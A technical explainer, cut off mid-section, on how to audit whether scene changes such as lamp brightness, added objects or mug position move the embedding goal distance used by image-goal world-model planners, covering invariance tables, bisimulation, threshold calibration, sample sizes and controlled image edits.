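# How to test which scene changes move the distance to a goal image

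## How a planner uses the distance to a goal image

In image-goal planning, a person gives a robot or simulated agent its task as a picture of the finished scene, and software searches for actions that would bring the camera's view close to that picture. *Rearrangement* (2020), which proposed a common challenge for robots that tidy rooms, describes taking a picture as a convenient way to state a goal. A person can set a new task by supplying a new picture, without writing a new scoring rule.

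"Close" needs a definition. Pixel-by-pixel comparison is a poor one, since a slight shift of the camera changes almost every pixel. The systems at issue here pass both images through an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers. That list is the image's embedding. The goal distance is the distance between the embedding of an actual or predicted scene and the embedding of the goal image. Two further components turn this distance into behaviour. A world model is a network that predicts the next embedding from the current one and an action. The planner is the search procedure that picks the action sequence with the lowest predicted goal distance. (Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, use "world model" for the encoder and the predictor together. For an audit the narrower sense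 is handier, because the two can fail separately.)

For example, someone puts a mug on a kitchen shelf, photographs it, moves the mug back to the counter, and gives the photo to a robot arm as its goal. In the photo, the lamp is on and the shelf holds only the mug.

### One planning cycle

Most planners of this kind search with the cross-entropy method, a procedure of repeated guessing and narrowing. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes it in full. For the mug, it works as follows.

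1. The encoder turns the goal photo into an embedding, z_g, and the current camera image into another, z_0.
2. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve for each number in each action). In most of the first batch the arm does nothing useful.
3. For every sequence, the world model predicts the embedding after the first action, takes that prediction as input for the second action, and so on to the end. The search needs no predicted images, only embeddings.
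4. The planner measures the distance from each final predicted embedding to z_g and keeps the few sequences with the lowest values.
5. It resets the mean and spread of the Gaussian to those of the sequences it kept, then draws a new batch from there.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the movements in each batch become more alike. The arm then carries out only the first action or the first few, the camera takes a new image, and the search starts again. Engineers call this outer loop model predictive control. It corrects for prediction errors. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, success in a two-room navigation task rose from 74% when the agent executed the whole plan without replanning to 96% when it replanned.

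The released configuration used in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) runs 30 rounds of 300 candidates and keeps 30 from each round, so the planner computes 9,000 goal distances before the agent moves. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robot planner V-JEPA 2-AC scores 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds and takes 16 seconds per action on one graphics card.

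*Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) states that the cross-entropy method orders candidates by latent distance alone. Some systems add a second distance to a goal state, computed from the arm's own position sensors. The planner doesn't separately check that the mug is upright or that nobody is in the way, so such things can influence the arm only through the embedding.

The agent therefore approaches the goal only if a lower distance reflects real progress, as *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) states in describing its method. This condition often holds near the goal. Assran and colleagues plotted the distance for a reaching task in which the correct movement was 0.1 units along one axis. The minimum lay at about 0.05 along that axis, so the direction was right but the movement was half the correct length. Farther from the goal, the condition can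 fail. In the simulated rooms of Mylonas and Spyropoulos's *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), a ball just across a wall from its target appears close to the goal, though it still has to travel around through a doorway.

### The distances in use, and what they run over

Three systems will recur, and they differ in what they compare.

DINO-WM uses DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained on a large general collection of pictures. The encoder is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while the world model is trained. It divides the image into a grid of 14 × 14 square patches and produces 384 numbers for each patch. The goal distance is the squared Euclidean distance between the two embeddings, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers.

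V-JEPA 2-AC also has a frozen encoder, which Meta trained on more than a million hours of video. Its world model has about 300 million parameters and was trained on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. The encoder turns each frame into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, with 1,408 numbers per patch. The goal distance is the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences.

LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) is much smaller, with around 15 million parameters in total. Its encoder learns together with the world model from recordings of the environment in which the agent will act. The encoder compresses the entire image into a single vector of 192 numbers. The goal distance is again squared Euclidean.

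| Model | Encoder | Embedding of one image | Goal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | DINOv2, frozen | 196 patch vectors, 75,264 numbers in all | squared Euclidean |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | V-JEPA 2, frozen | 256 patch vectors, 360,448 numbers in all | L1 |
| LeWorldModel | trained with the world model | one vector, 192 numbers | squared Euclidean |

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) scales its model up to 8 billion parameters and keeps the L1 distance over patch grids, but takes in several camera views at once. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) pools the patches into one vector and scores by similarity. Terver and colleagues compared L1 with Euclidean (L2) costs and recommend L2 for both simulated navigation and real manipulation.

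The choice between a grid and a single vector matters a lot for control. When Zhou and colleagues replaced DINOv2's patch grid with the same network's single summary vector, success at pushing a T-shaped block into position fell from 90% to 44%. In an easy maze the two performed almost equally well (98% and 96%). They explain that a single vector loses spatial detail. The grid also helps with an audit because it shows which patches contribute to the distance. These contributions should be interpreted with caution, since the encoders let every patch exchange information with every other, so a new object can also change the vectors of patches it does not cover.

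The choice of distance also affects which scene change counts more, even with the same encoder and scenes. As a simplified example, suppose the encoder gives one number for each patch in a 16 × 16 grid, and the scene initially matches the goal exactly. A dimmer lamp shifts all 256 patches by 1, while a bowl shifts 10 patches by 6. Under L1, the lamp adds 256 to the distance and the bowl adds 60. Under the squared Euclidean distance, the lamp still adds 256, but the bowl adds 360. An auditor therefore has to use the same distance as the planner.

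### Why the encoder becomes part of the goal

The person who took the photo wanted the mug on the shelf, but the photo also shows the lamplight, the bare shelf, the wall behind it and the arm in whatever pose it had. Nothing in the photo indicates that only the mug matters. The cost formula that Mylonas and Spyropoulos give combines all the patches into one number with equal weight, so a mug that fills 4 of 256 patches supplies under 2% of the terms.

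How much each item counts depends on how strongly the encoder responds to it. If dimming the lamp moves the embedding a long way, then "lamp at full brightness" is in effect part of the task, though nobody asked for it. If tipping the mug over barely moves the embedding, then "upright" is not part of the task, even though the photo shows the mug upright. Terver and colleagues describe the promise of planning in embedding space as abstracting away irrelevant details. But an encoder learns what to respond to in training, before anyone has chosen a task, and a detail that is irrelevant to a task involving the mug, such as whether the lamp is on, may be the whole point of another task.

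There is some evidence that training can make a model respond more to changes in position than to changes in colour. Maes and colleagues altered recordings by abruptly changing an object's colour or teleporting objects to random places. LeWorldModel's prediction error rose significantly after teleportation in all three test environments, while the rise after colour changes was smaller and not significant. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because prediction error compares a forecast with what happened next, while the planner compares a forecast with the goal.

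Two other papers show what people normally mean by a goal image. *Semantically Grounded Object Matching for Robust Robotic Scene Rearrangement* (2021) argues that a goal image should indicate where a mug or a plate goes, regardless of the object's exact appearance. Its method cuts out the objects and matches them before anything moves. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) gave robot policies synthetic goal images and found that success correlated with whether the image showed the right object in the right final state (a rank correlation of about 0.9), while photorealism made no difference. Those policies had learned from examples how to act on a goal image. A plain distance between embeddings involves neither object matching nor this training, so we can't assume either result applies to it without testing.

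A photo can also leave out things that matter. *Rearrangement* points out that a photo doesn't specify the position of an object outside the frame, and that it is a clumsy way to ask for one thing to be inside another. Longer tasks may need several photos, and the lighting and clutter in each become part of the goal. For picking up and placing a cup, Assran and colleagues gave V-JEPA 2-AC two intermediate photos as well as the final one. RoboJEPA uses a single final photo, but its largest version completed only 27% of pick-and-place attempts on a real arm.

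### Invariance, equivariance and displacement

In the kitchen example, one thing has changed since the photo when the arm is about to start. Someone may have dimmed the lamp, put a bowl on the shelf, or be standing beside the shelf with a hand on it. Each of these is a change in one scene factor, a property of the scene that can vary alone. A nuisance factor is one that the audit's author decides should not affect the goal distance. Lamp brightness is an easy candidate, but the hand is not.

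Write E for the encoder, x for the camera image before the change and x′ for the image after it. The displacement is

δ = E(x′) − E(x),

which records how far and in what direction the embedding moves. If the embedding stays the same when the lamp dims, so that δ is zero, the encoder is invariant to lamp brightness. Exact invariance is rare, and in practice one asks whether δ is small beside the displacement from a change that ought to count, such as moving the mug from the counter to the shelf.

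An encoder is equivariant to mug position if its embedding changes predictably when the mug moves. For example, if the mug slides ten centimetres to the left, one rule gives the new embedding from the old one, and that rule is the same for every kitchen and every mug. Invariance is the special case in which the rule leaves the embedding unchanged. A planner needs the embedding to respond to the mug's position. An encoder that was invariant to it would assign the same goal distance to a mug on the shelf and a mug on the counter, so the distance could not guide the search.

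A large displacement does not by itself mean a large rise in the goal distance. For the squared Euclidean distance, expanding the square gives

‖E(x′) − z_g‖² − ‖E(x) − z_g‖² = 2 (E(x) − z_g) · δ + ‖δ‖².

The last term is never negative. The term before it is positive if δ points away from the goal embedding and negative if δ points towards it. When the mug is already in place and the scene matches the photo, that term is zero, so any displacement raises the distance. Earlier in the task, a displacement can lower the distance. For example, while the mug is still on the counter, the encoder might embed a bowl on the shelf somewhat like a mug on the shelf, so adding the bowl would lower the distance and count as progress.

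### The audit question

For each of these changes, we need to measure whether it alters the goal distance and by how much. We also need to measure separately whether it alters the planner's choice, because the planner only compares candidates with one another. Suppose two action sequences, A and B, have distances of 40 and 42, so the planner prefers A. Dimming the lamp adds 15 to both, and the planner still prefers A, at 55 against 57. Adding the bowl raises A's distance by 3, because A ends with the bowl in plain view, but doesn't change B's, because the arm blocks the camera's view of the bowl. The planner now prefers B, at 42 against 43, even though the bowl changed the distance much less than the lamp did.

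If a change adds the same displacement δ to both predicted embeddings, ẑ_A and ẑ_B, the gap between their squared distances to the goal shifts by 2 (ẑ_A − ẑ_B) · δ, because the ‖δ‖² terms cancel. Only the part of δ that lies along ẑ_A − ẑ_B affects the gap, so even a large displacement at right angles to that difference does not change which candidate the planner chooses.

Changes that the arm can undo deserve particular attention because the planner may choose actions that undo them. The arm cannot brighten the lamp, but it can push the bowl off the shelf. If the world model predicts that a plan will do this, the plan scores better because the predicted scene matches the bare shelf in the goal photo. Similarly, if the encoder responds strongly to a hand, any movement that gets the hand out of the picture may score better, so a strong response does not by itself make the planner safer around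 people.

Measurements can use embeddings of real images or the world model's predictions, and the two should be kept separate. Mylonas and Spyropoulos rendered the ball at every permitted position and encoded those images directly, which removed prediction error from the result. However, a test of the encoder alone could miss faults in the world model. Assran and colleagues had to try several camera positions by hand before V-JEPA 2-AC worked well, and they attribute this to the world model, which has to infer the arm's axes of motion from the image. Tests of the planner's choice must also control for randomness in the search, since two runs on an unchanged scene can settle on different actions. The runs before and after a scene change should start from the same random seed, and an auditor should know how often changing only the seed changes the choice.

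## Deciding in advance which changes should move the distance

Suppose an auditor puts a bowl on the shelf beside the mug and the goal distance rises by 12. Whether that is a fault depends on what the person who took the goal photo wanted. If they wanted the mug put away, the bowl is a nuisance factor and the distance should not have changed. If they wanted the shelf to look the way it does in the photo, the rise is correct. The photo is consistent with both goals, and the encoder has no information about which one the person had in mind.

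An auditor has to write down the expected results before the first measurement, because almost any result can be explained afterwards. For example, if the auditor adds clutter to a scene, a rise in the distance can be presented as good sensitivity and no rise as good robustness.

### A table for the mug

The tolerances in the table need a unit, since embedding distances have no natural one. A convenient unit, R, is the increase in goal distance when the mug is 5 cm from its place in the photo and nothing else differs. The 5 cm is an illustrative value for the smallest error the owner wants corrected. The auditor can write tolerances as fractions of R before knowing whether the encoder's distances are in the tenths or the thousands.

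| Scene factor | Range | Expected response | Tolerance | Cost of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp brightness | full down to 30% | none | within 0.3 R | arm keeps adjusting a mug that is already in place |
| Shadow | one, anywhere on the shelf | none | within 0.3 R | as for the lamp |
| Bowl on the shelf | at least 10 cm from the mug's place | none | within 0.3 R | arm pushes the bowl off |
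| Pattern on the mug | five mugs of one shape | none | within 0.5 R | no other mug ever counts as put away |
| Mug position | 5 to 30 cm from its place | rise | at least 0.8 R, with no drop as the error grows | mug ends up in the wrong place |
| Mug tipped over | on its side, any direction | rise | at least R | a mug that may roll off counts as finished |
| Mug moving from counter to shelf | ten positions along the way | fall | at most one step upwards | planner stalls partway |

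Rows for people, such as a hand on the shelf, need more care and come later.

The limit is 0.3 R because if dimming the lamp could add a full R, a dim shelf with the mug in place would score the same as a bright shelf with the mug 5 cm off. The range of each change matters too. A bowl standing exactly where the mug should go prevents the arm from finishing, so that case needs its own row with a different answer.

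Each row also needs a starting scene. The auditor should test the "none" rows both with the mug in place and with it still on the counter, because a bowl might lower the distance only when the mug is on the counter.

### Judgement, and lists of variables

The quickest way to fill in the expected responses is to ask whoever designed the task. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, describe such responses in passing for a robot that pours coffee. They write that a messy counter or the wall colour shouldn't much change what the robot does, and that it should treat two mugs with slightly different patterns almost alike. Asking the designer works best when they know why the task exists, because only then will "tipped over" get its own row. But designers list what comes to mind, and the method doesn't reveal what they forgot. Having two people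 fill in the table separately helps a little, since disagreement on a row usually means the task isn't fully specified.

A more systematic method starts by listing the task-state variables, such as the mug's coordinates and tilt. Changes to these variables should move the distance, and other changes should not. A simulator already records such variables, so they can also be used to predict how much the distance should move, since scenes whose variables differ more should be further apart.

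However, a badly chosen list can give the wrong sizes. *SWIM* (Hu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when every listed variable gets equal weight. Simulators often store a joint angle as its sine and cosine, so if a list holds the mug's height and one joint angle, the angle supplies two of the three terms and counts double. Variables irrelevant to the task also add to the total difference. The paper proves a bound on how far the planner's chosen outcome can fall short of the best available one. One term in the bound grows with the mismatch between the weights used and the weights the task requires, and that term remains even if the embedding distances match the listed variables perfectly.

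Hu and colleagues address this by learning the weights. They train a network to predict the recorded action from the current state and the change that followed, with each variable's change passing through a gate between 0 and 1. Variables that don't help the prediction end up with low gates. The researchers then used the weights to train LeWorldModel's encoder with SCALE, a method that aligns embedding distances with state distances. With the best setting for each task, planning success on five simulated tasks was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than with equal weights.

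The direct test of irrelevant variables gave a weaker result. The researchers added 26 variables from unrelated recordings to the 22 that described a block-moving task. With equal weights, the success rate fell from 75.5% to 74.2%, and learned weights raised it to 75.2%. These figures come from a single training run, with about 600 episodes per figure, so differences this small could easily be chance. The bound supports the case against careless lists more than this experiment does.

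An auditor shouldn't copy the learned weights into the table either, because the gates measure what helps to predict an action, not what the owner wants done. At one setting, five of the 22 variables kept gates of at least 0.5: the height of the gripper, the height of the block and three joint-angle terms. Neither horizontal coordinate of the block was among them, although the task is to move the block.

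Lists also default to the answer "none" for anything nobody recorded, such as a crack in the mug, and this is easy to overlook.

### Control relevance

Bisimulation avoids the list altogether. Roughly, two scenes are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to scenes that are again bisimilar. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, turn this yes-or-no relation into a distance:

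d(s, s′) = max over a of [ c_R · |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + c_T · W_d(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ]

- s and s′ are the two scenes, and a is an action. The maximum picks the action for which the scenes differ most.
- r(s, a) is the reward, a number that scores how good it is to take action a in scene s.
- P(s, a) gives the probability of each possible next scene.
- W_d is a transport cost. Picture the probabilities in P(s, a) as piles of sand to be rearranged into those of P(s′, a), where moving a grain from one scene to another costs the distance d between them. W_d is the cheapest total.
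- c_R and c_T weight the two terms. Ferns and colleagues suggest c_T = γ and c_R = 1 − γ, where γ, a number below 1, is the discount on future rewards.

The distance d appears on both sides of the equation, so one computes it in rounds, starting from zero for every pair. The first round separates only scenes with different immediate rewards. The second also separates scenes from which the same action leads to scenes with different rewards. Each later round accounts for reward differences one action further ahead.

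If the reward in the kitchen is for having the mug in place, dimming the lamp changes neither the reward nor what any action does. The two scenes are therefore at distance zero, and the row reads "none" without anyone having to judge it. The method works best in cases like this, where the reward and the dynamics are both known. For a version that follows a fixed policy, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong show that a small distance between two scenes implies a small difference in their expected total reward, provided c_T is at least γ.

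The bowl is a harder case because an arm sweeping along the shelf may hit it and drop the mug. The bowl therefore changes what some actions lead to, and its bisimulation distance is above zero, yet the table lists "none" for it. Both answers are reasonable, since the world model must represent the bowl for the arm to avoid it, but the bowl's presence shouldn't increase the goal distance. An auditor can use control relevance to identify what the system must be able to represent, but only some of those things should count toward the distance from the goal.

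The larger difficulty is that image-goal planners usually have no reward function. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) drop the reward term and use the dynamics term to train an extra encoder on top of frozen features like DINO-WM's. They argue that rewards would tie the encoder to one task, whereas these planners should accept goals chosen later. In their maze task, a reward predictor also added almost no training signal. Their planner still performed well when the background changed.

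Without the reward term, the formula ignores an injury to a person beside the shelf, just as it ignores the lamp, if the injury lasts and doesn't affect how the arm, the mug or anything else in the model moves. Toso and colleagues don't discuss this case. Let D be the largest distance between any two scenes that differ only in whether the person has been hurt. After any action, the two scenes still differ only in the injury, so the transport cost is at most D. This gives D ≤ c_T · D, and since c_T is below 1, D must be zero.

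Restoring the reward term fixes this only if the reward covers people. If an injury lowers the reward by Δ at every step, then D = c_R · Δ / (1 − c_T), which equals Δ with the weights that Ferns and colleagues suggest. If the reward covers only the mug, Δ is zero and so is D. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong similarly warn that, in their own method, discarding information the agent deems unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in situations it hasn't met.

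The same argument applies to the mug. If rewards don't differ anywhere, every pair of scenes has distance zero, as a four-state example in Ferns and colleagues' paper illustrates. Toso and colleagues prevent this collapse by adding a training term that forces the embeddings to keep a minimum spread. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, replace the true reward with a noisy prediction of it, which keeps distances above zero even where real rewards are absent. Both methods are useful for training, but neither helps with the table, because spread and noise keep scenes apart regardless of which differences anyone cares about.

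A list of variables is a good first draft, which the designer should correct using their own judgement. Bisimulation is most useful for checking each row marked "none", by asking whether the change could make any action turn out differently or make the outcome better or worse for anyone.

### From a distance to a pass or fail

The tolerances above are thresholds on a change in distance. Many systems also need a threshold on the distance itself, for instance to decide that the mug is in place and the arm can stop. In *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism*, Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues (2025) built a formal language around such thresholds, embedding temporal logic. Its basic statement, or predicate, is "close enough to this image", written dist(z, z_g) ≤ ε, where z is the current embedding, z_g the embedding of the target image and ε the threshold. Operators such as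 "eventually" and "always" combine predicates into requirements. The kitchen task might become "eventually within ε₁ of the goal photo, and always more than ε₂ away from a photo of a mug lying on its side".

A distance of 1 between two positions can mean one metre, but Kapoor and colleagues ask what a distance of 0.1 between two embeddings means, and they call setting thresholds an open challenge. The same threshold can be strict for one encoder and lax for another, and its meaning also depends on whether the distance is L1 or L2. A threshold is arbitrary if it isn't tied to a consequence in the scene, as when someone picks a round number, carries over a value from another encoder, or adjusts the threshold until the results look right.

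Labelled examples can tie the distance threshold to the true state of the scene. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to set the threshold from recorded runs in which the true state of every frame is known. The first tries each observed distance as the threshold and keeps the one with the best F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses. The second, conformal calibration, limits the misses. It takes the largest distance in each run among the frames where the condition held, sorts these values and picks one near the top. With 40 runs and a permitted error of 10%, it picks the 37th smallest. The monitor then has at least a 90% chance of recognising every frame in which the condition holds in a new run of the same kind. In a simulated driving task, conformal calibration raised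 the share of such frames recognised from 83% to 93%, but the share of detections that were correct fell from 87% to 79%.

The guarantee only limits how often a finished shelf fails the check. A very generous threshold would satisfy it and still pass a tipped mug. Where a false "finished" does more harm, the auditor can reverse the procedure by taking from each run the smallest distance among frames in which the mug is tipped or at least 5 cm off, and setting the threshold just below the fourth smallest of these 40 distances. This may reject some shelves that are fine. If it rejects most of them, the encoder doesn't separate the two cases and no threshold will work. Kapoor and colleagues had a similar problem when a robot had to sort blocks into boxes by colour. Their best F1 score was 0.59 for sorting, compared with 0.90 for stacking.

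### How many scenes

Once each scene yields a pass or a fail, the table needs one more entry, the number of scenes per row. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the scenes are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 300 clean scenes the bound is just under 1%. With 50, the number of start and goal pairs that Toso and colleagues use per condition, even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

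A single failure in 300 scenes raises the bound to about 1.6%, and getting back below 1% takes roughly 475 scenes with no second failure. The auditor should fix n beforehand, since adding scenes until the figure looks acceptable invalidates the bound. Showing with 95% confidence that all seven rows have failure rates below 1% takes about 500 scenes per row with no failures.

Independence is the easiest condition to violate in an audit. Ten kitchens photographed at 30 lamp settings make 300 images, but if failures depend mostly on the kitchen, the effective sample size is closer to 10 and the bound is closer to 26%. The "below 1%" bound, like a conformal threshold, also holds only for scenes drawn in the same way as the test scenes. Three hundred clean results from tidy kitchens in daylight do not limit the failure rate in a cluttered kitchen at night.

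## Changing one thing at a time and measuring the response

The table for the mug lists how the goal distance should respond when the lamp dims, a bowl appears or the mug moves. To check a row, an auditor changes that row's factor in steps, keeps the rest of the scene fixed, and measures how the embedding and the goal distance respond. Errors tend to arise because the image often changes in another, unintended way, and because the length of the embedding's displacement is easy to misread.

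### The procedure

1. Fix the scene. Put the mug in its starting place, park the arm, lock the camera, and note everything else that could vary. In a simulator, save the full state.
2. Choose the steps. For the lamp these might be 100%, 85%, 70%, 50% and 30% of full brightness, and for the mug 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 cm from its place. Small changes need closer steps, because the response often levels off as the change grows.
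3. Make one image per step, then restore the original scene and take that image again. If the last image differs from the first by more than two shots in a row do, something else has drifted, such as the daylight.
4. Encode every image with the planner's own encoder, using the same cropping and resizing as the planner.
5. For each step, compute the length of the displacement, ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, and the change in goal distance. Plot both against the size of the change.
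6. Repeat in other scenes, and plot the median with a band covering the middle half of the scenes.

In step 4, the auditor has to switch LeWorldModel to evaluation mode, as the planner does. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) points out that in training mode, the same photo can get different embeddings in different batches. This happens because the last part of the encoder uses batch normalisation, which in that mode rescales each image's numbers according to the other images in the batch.

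A displacement curve that stays near zero shows invariance. One that climbs and then levels off shows saturation, where a larger change in the scene no longer raises the distance. In the goal-distance curve for the mug's position, a dip is the worst shape. If the distance falls again as the mug moves from 10 to 20 cm away from its goal position, the planner may stop there and leave the mug in the wrong place.

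### A floor and a ceiling

Each plot needs two reference lines, to show whether a displacement is short or long.

The floor is the distance between two images of the same, unchanged scene. It is zero in a deterministic simulator, but two photographs never match exactly, if only because of sensor noise. In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) compared photos of the same scene that look nearly identical but were taken with different camera settings, and found that even these small differences affect vision models. A good example to follow when measuring the floor is ImageNet-ES Diverse, a set of test photographs from *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* by Baek, Han and colleagues (2025). It includes five automatic-exposure shots of every scene under each light setting. Five shots make ten pairs, and the median distance across them would serve as the floor.

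Besides taking two shots in a row, the auditor should remove anything a person handles, such as the mug, put it back and photograph it again, because every later step will include the small error in replacing it.

Noise also lengthens the measured displacements. If the noise is independent from shot to shot, its squared length adds to that of the true displacement, so the auditor can subtract the squared noise floor from the squared measurement and take the square root. For example, a measured displacement of 5 with a noise floor of 3 gives a corrected displacement of √(25 − 9) = 4.

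The ceiling is the median distance between unrelated scenes. For the mug, these should be random pairs of frames from the same kitchen, because pairs from different kitchens would raise the ceiling and make every response look small. A response near the ceiling means that, by the planner's distance measure, the changed scene is about as far from the original as a random frame from that kitchen.

A percentage of the ceiling depends on whether it is measured in distance or squared distance. Half the ceiling in distance is a quarter of it in squared distance, which DINO-WM and LeWorldModel minimise.

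### Renders, photographs and generated edits

The changed image can come from a simulator, a camera or image-editing software. These give the auditor different degrees of control, and any of them can change something besides the feature being tested.

Simulators give the most control. *PUG* (2023), a family of image datasets rendered with a video game engine, includes 215,040 pictures of animals, one for every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four surface textures and four camera orientations. For every picture, there are therefore others that differ from it in exactly one factor. A render takes about a second, so rendering thousands of scenes is practical.

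The auditor should leave in side effects that would also occur in a real kitchen, such as the mug's shadow moving with the mug. But moving an object by editing its coordinates can leave it hanging in mid-air or overlapping another object, and the encoder may respond to that as well as to the move.

The renderer can also differ from the one that produced the encoder's training images. Bhosikar and colleagues checked this by rendering recorded frames again from exactly the same state. In three of their four simulated tasks, the new image's embedding was very close to the old one's, at a median squared distance of 0.34 or less, while moving the task's object produced a distance of more than 200. In the fourth, a jointed-arm task called Reacher, the new renderer shifted the checkerboard floor pattern slightly. That alone moved the embedding by 223 squared units, more than the 193 from turning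 the arm by 23°, and halved the planner's success rate. Anyone who compared a recorded frame with a new render of a moved arm would have attributed the floor's effect to the arm. Re-rendering an unchanged scene takes little time and should come before any other measurement.

Staged photographs can be taken with the robot's own camera, so their realism isn't in question. The main risk is the camera's automatic settings. When the lamp dims, automatic exposure compensates in up to three ways. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes their effects on the picture: higher sensor sensitivity (ISO) can add noise, a slower shutter can blur anything that moves, and a wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus. If these settings are left on automatic, a test of lamp brightness is partly a test of noise and blur, and the picture may hardly get darker.

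To prevent such changes, Kotseruba and Tsotsos worked in a blacked-out room with two LED panels, checked the light with a lux meter, kept the camera on a tripod and triggered it from a laptop. They photographed only inanimate objects, so that nothing would move during long exposures. One pass through the camera settings took 40 to 60 minutes per scene and light level. An audit needs far fewer settings, but the light in a kitchen with a window can change a good deal even in 20 minutes. Kotseruba and Tsotsos fixed the white balance separately for each light level, which suits their study of camera settings. An audit of lamp brightness should keep a single white balance throughout, or the colour will change along with the brightness.

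If the robot's camera uses automatic exposure in service, the auditor should run the lamp test twice, once with fixed settings to isolate the effect of the light and once with automatic settings to see what will reach the encoder in practice.

For an audit, photographing the real mug is better than photographing a picture of it, though a picture can save work. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains that the original ImageNet-ES photographs show a monitor, which emits its own light, while ImageNet-ES Diverse uses printed images, which respond more realistically to the lighting in the room. But a print has no depth, so the lamp can't cast the mug's shadow onto the shelf.

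Generated edits are the easiest way to add things that are awkward to stage. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used an image-editing model on a robot's camera images to change the lighting, recolour the table, and add objects or a person. They generated four versions of each edit, and a vision-language model picked the best one or rejected all four. They then used the distance between the edited images and normal ones, in the embedding space of the robot's own control network, to predict how often the robot would succeed under each of twelve changes. Over 500 real trials, the predictions were off by 0.10 on average for one control network and 0.19 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used real images of the changed scenes instead, the errors were 0.20 and 0.21, though from only a fifth as many images. So edits can be good enough to find changes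 worth a closer look. But those control networks had no goal image, and predicting a success rate is less demanding than measuring a displacement.

Majumdar and colleagues also report flaws in the edits. Changing the lighting did not change the shadows. An added object's geometry was inconsistent between the overhead and wrist cameras, which would matter for a planner like RoboJEPA that uses several views.

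An editing model may also alter things that the instruction didn't mention. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the editor Qwen-Image-Edit shifting an elephant while removing something else, and changing the tone of a person's portrait while adding an object. In an audit, the instruction "add a bowl" might also move the mug by a centimetre, and the auditor would then attribute the effect of moving the mug to the bowl. He and colleagues restrict the edit to a mask around the intended region, which raised Qwen-Image-Edit's consistency score for untouched objects from 86.5 to 91.8. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They also display the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two images, a quick check that an auditor can make on every edit.

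Unintended changes accumulate if each edit starts from the result of the last. In *ACEdit*, Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) found that an editor gradually lost detail and developed a strong colour shift when some of its instructions were "keep the image as is". After ten chained edits of real photographs, objects that no instruction had mentioned were at an average DINOv2 distance of 0.31 from their original versions. Their retrained editor reduced this to 0.20. DINO-WM uses DINOv2 as its encoder, so this drift could directly affect the goal distance.

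The auditor should generate every edit from the original image. Asking once for "a bowl 20 cm to the left of the mug" is safer than asking four times to move the bowl 5 cm further. The "keep the image as is" instruction is also useful, because the displacement it causes is the floor for generated edits.

Renders suit fine steps and large numbers of scenes, and photographs can then confirm the most important rows. If a render and a photograph of the same change give different results, the auditor should check whether anything else changed in either one before drawing any conclusion about the encoder.

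### From displacement to goal distance

With z as the current embedding and z_g as the goal embedding, a displacement δ changes the squared distance by ‖δ‖² + 2 δ · (z − z_g). Some numbers show how much the direction matters. Suppose that z is 10 away from the goal and δ has length 4:

| Direction of δ | ‖δ‖² | 2 δ · (z − z_g) | New squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight towards the goal | 16 | −80 | 36 |
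| at right angles to it | 16 | 0 | 116 |
| straight away from it | 16 | +80 | 196 |

The original squared distance was 100, so a displacement of the same length can cut it by almost two thirds or nearly double it, depending on its direction. The distance falls whenever the cosine of the angle between δ and the direction to the goal exceeds ‖δ‖ / (2 ‖z − z_g‖), which is 0.2 here.

This is why the "none" rows in the table need two starting scenes. If putting the mug 5 cm out of place gives a displacement of length 6, then R, the unit for the tolerances, is 36. When the mug is in place and the scene matches the photo, z equals z_g, so dimming the lamp, which gives a displacement of length 4, adds exactly 16, or 0.44 R, to the distance. That exceeds the tolerance of 0.3 R. With the mug on the counter, the same displacement could change the distance by −1.8 R to +2.7 R.

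In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually close to a right angle, so if the lamp's effect has nothing to do with the task, the rise should be near ‖δ‖². If the rise consistently differs from that value, dimming the lamp moves the embedding partly along the same line as progress on the task. The cosine is therefore worth reporting along with the length.

### The live image, the goal photo, or both

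The lamp may dim after someone takes the goal photo. Or the photo may come from a dark evening while the robot works in daylight, or both may come from the same dark evening. The auditor should test each case. If the change displaces the live embedding by δ and the goal embedding by γ, the squared distance changes by

‖δ − γ‖² + 2 (δ − γ) · (z − z_g).

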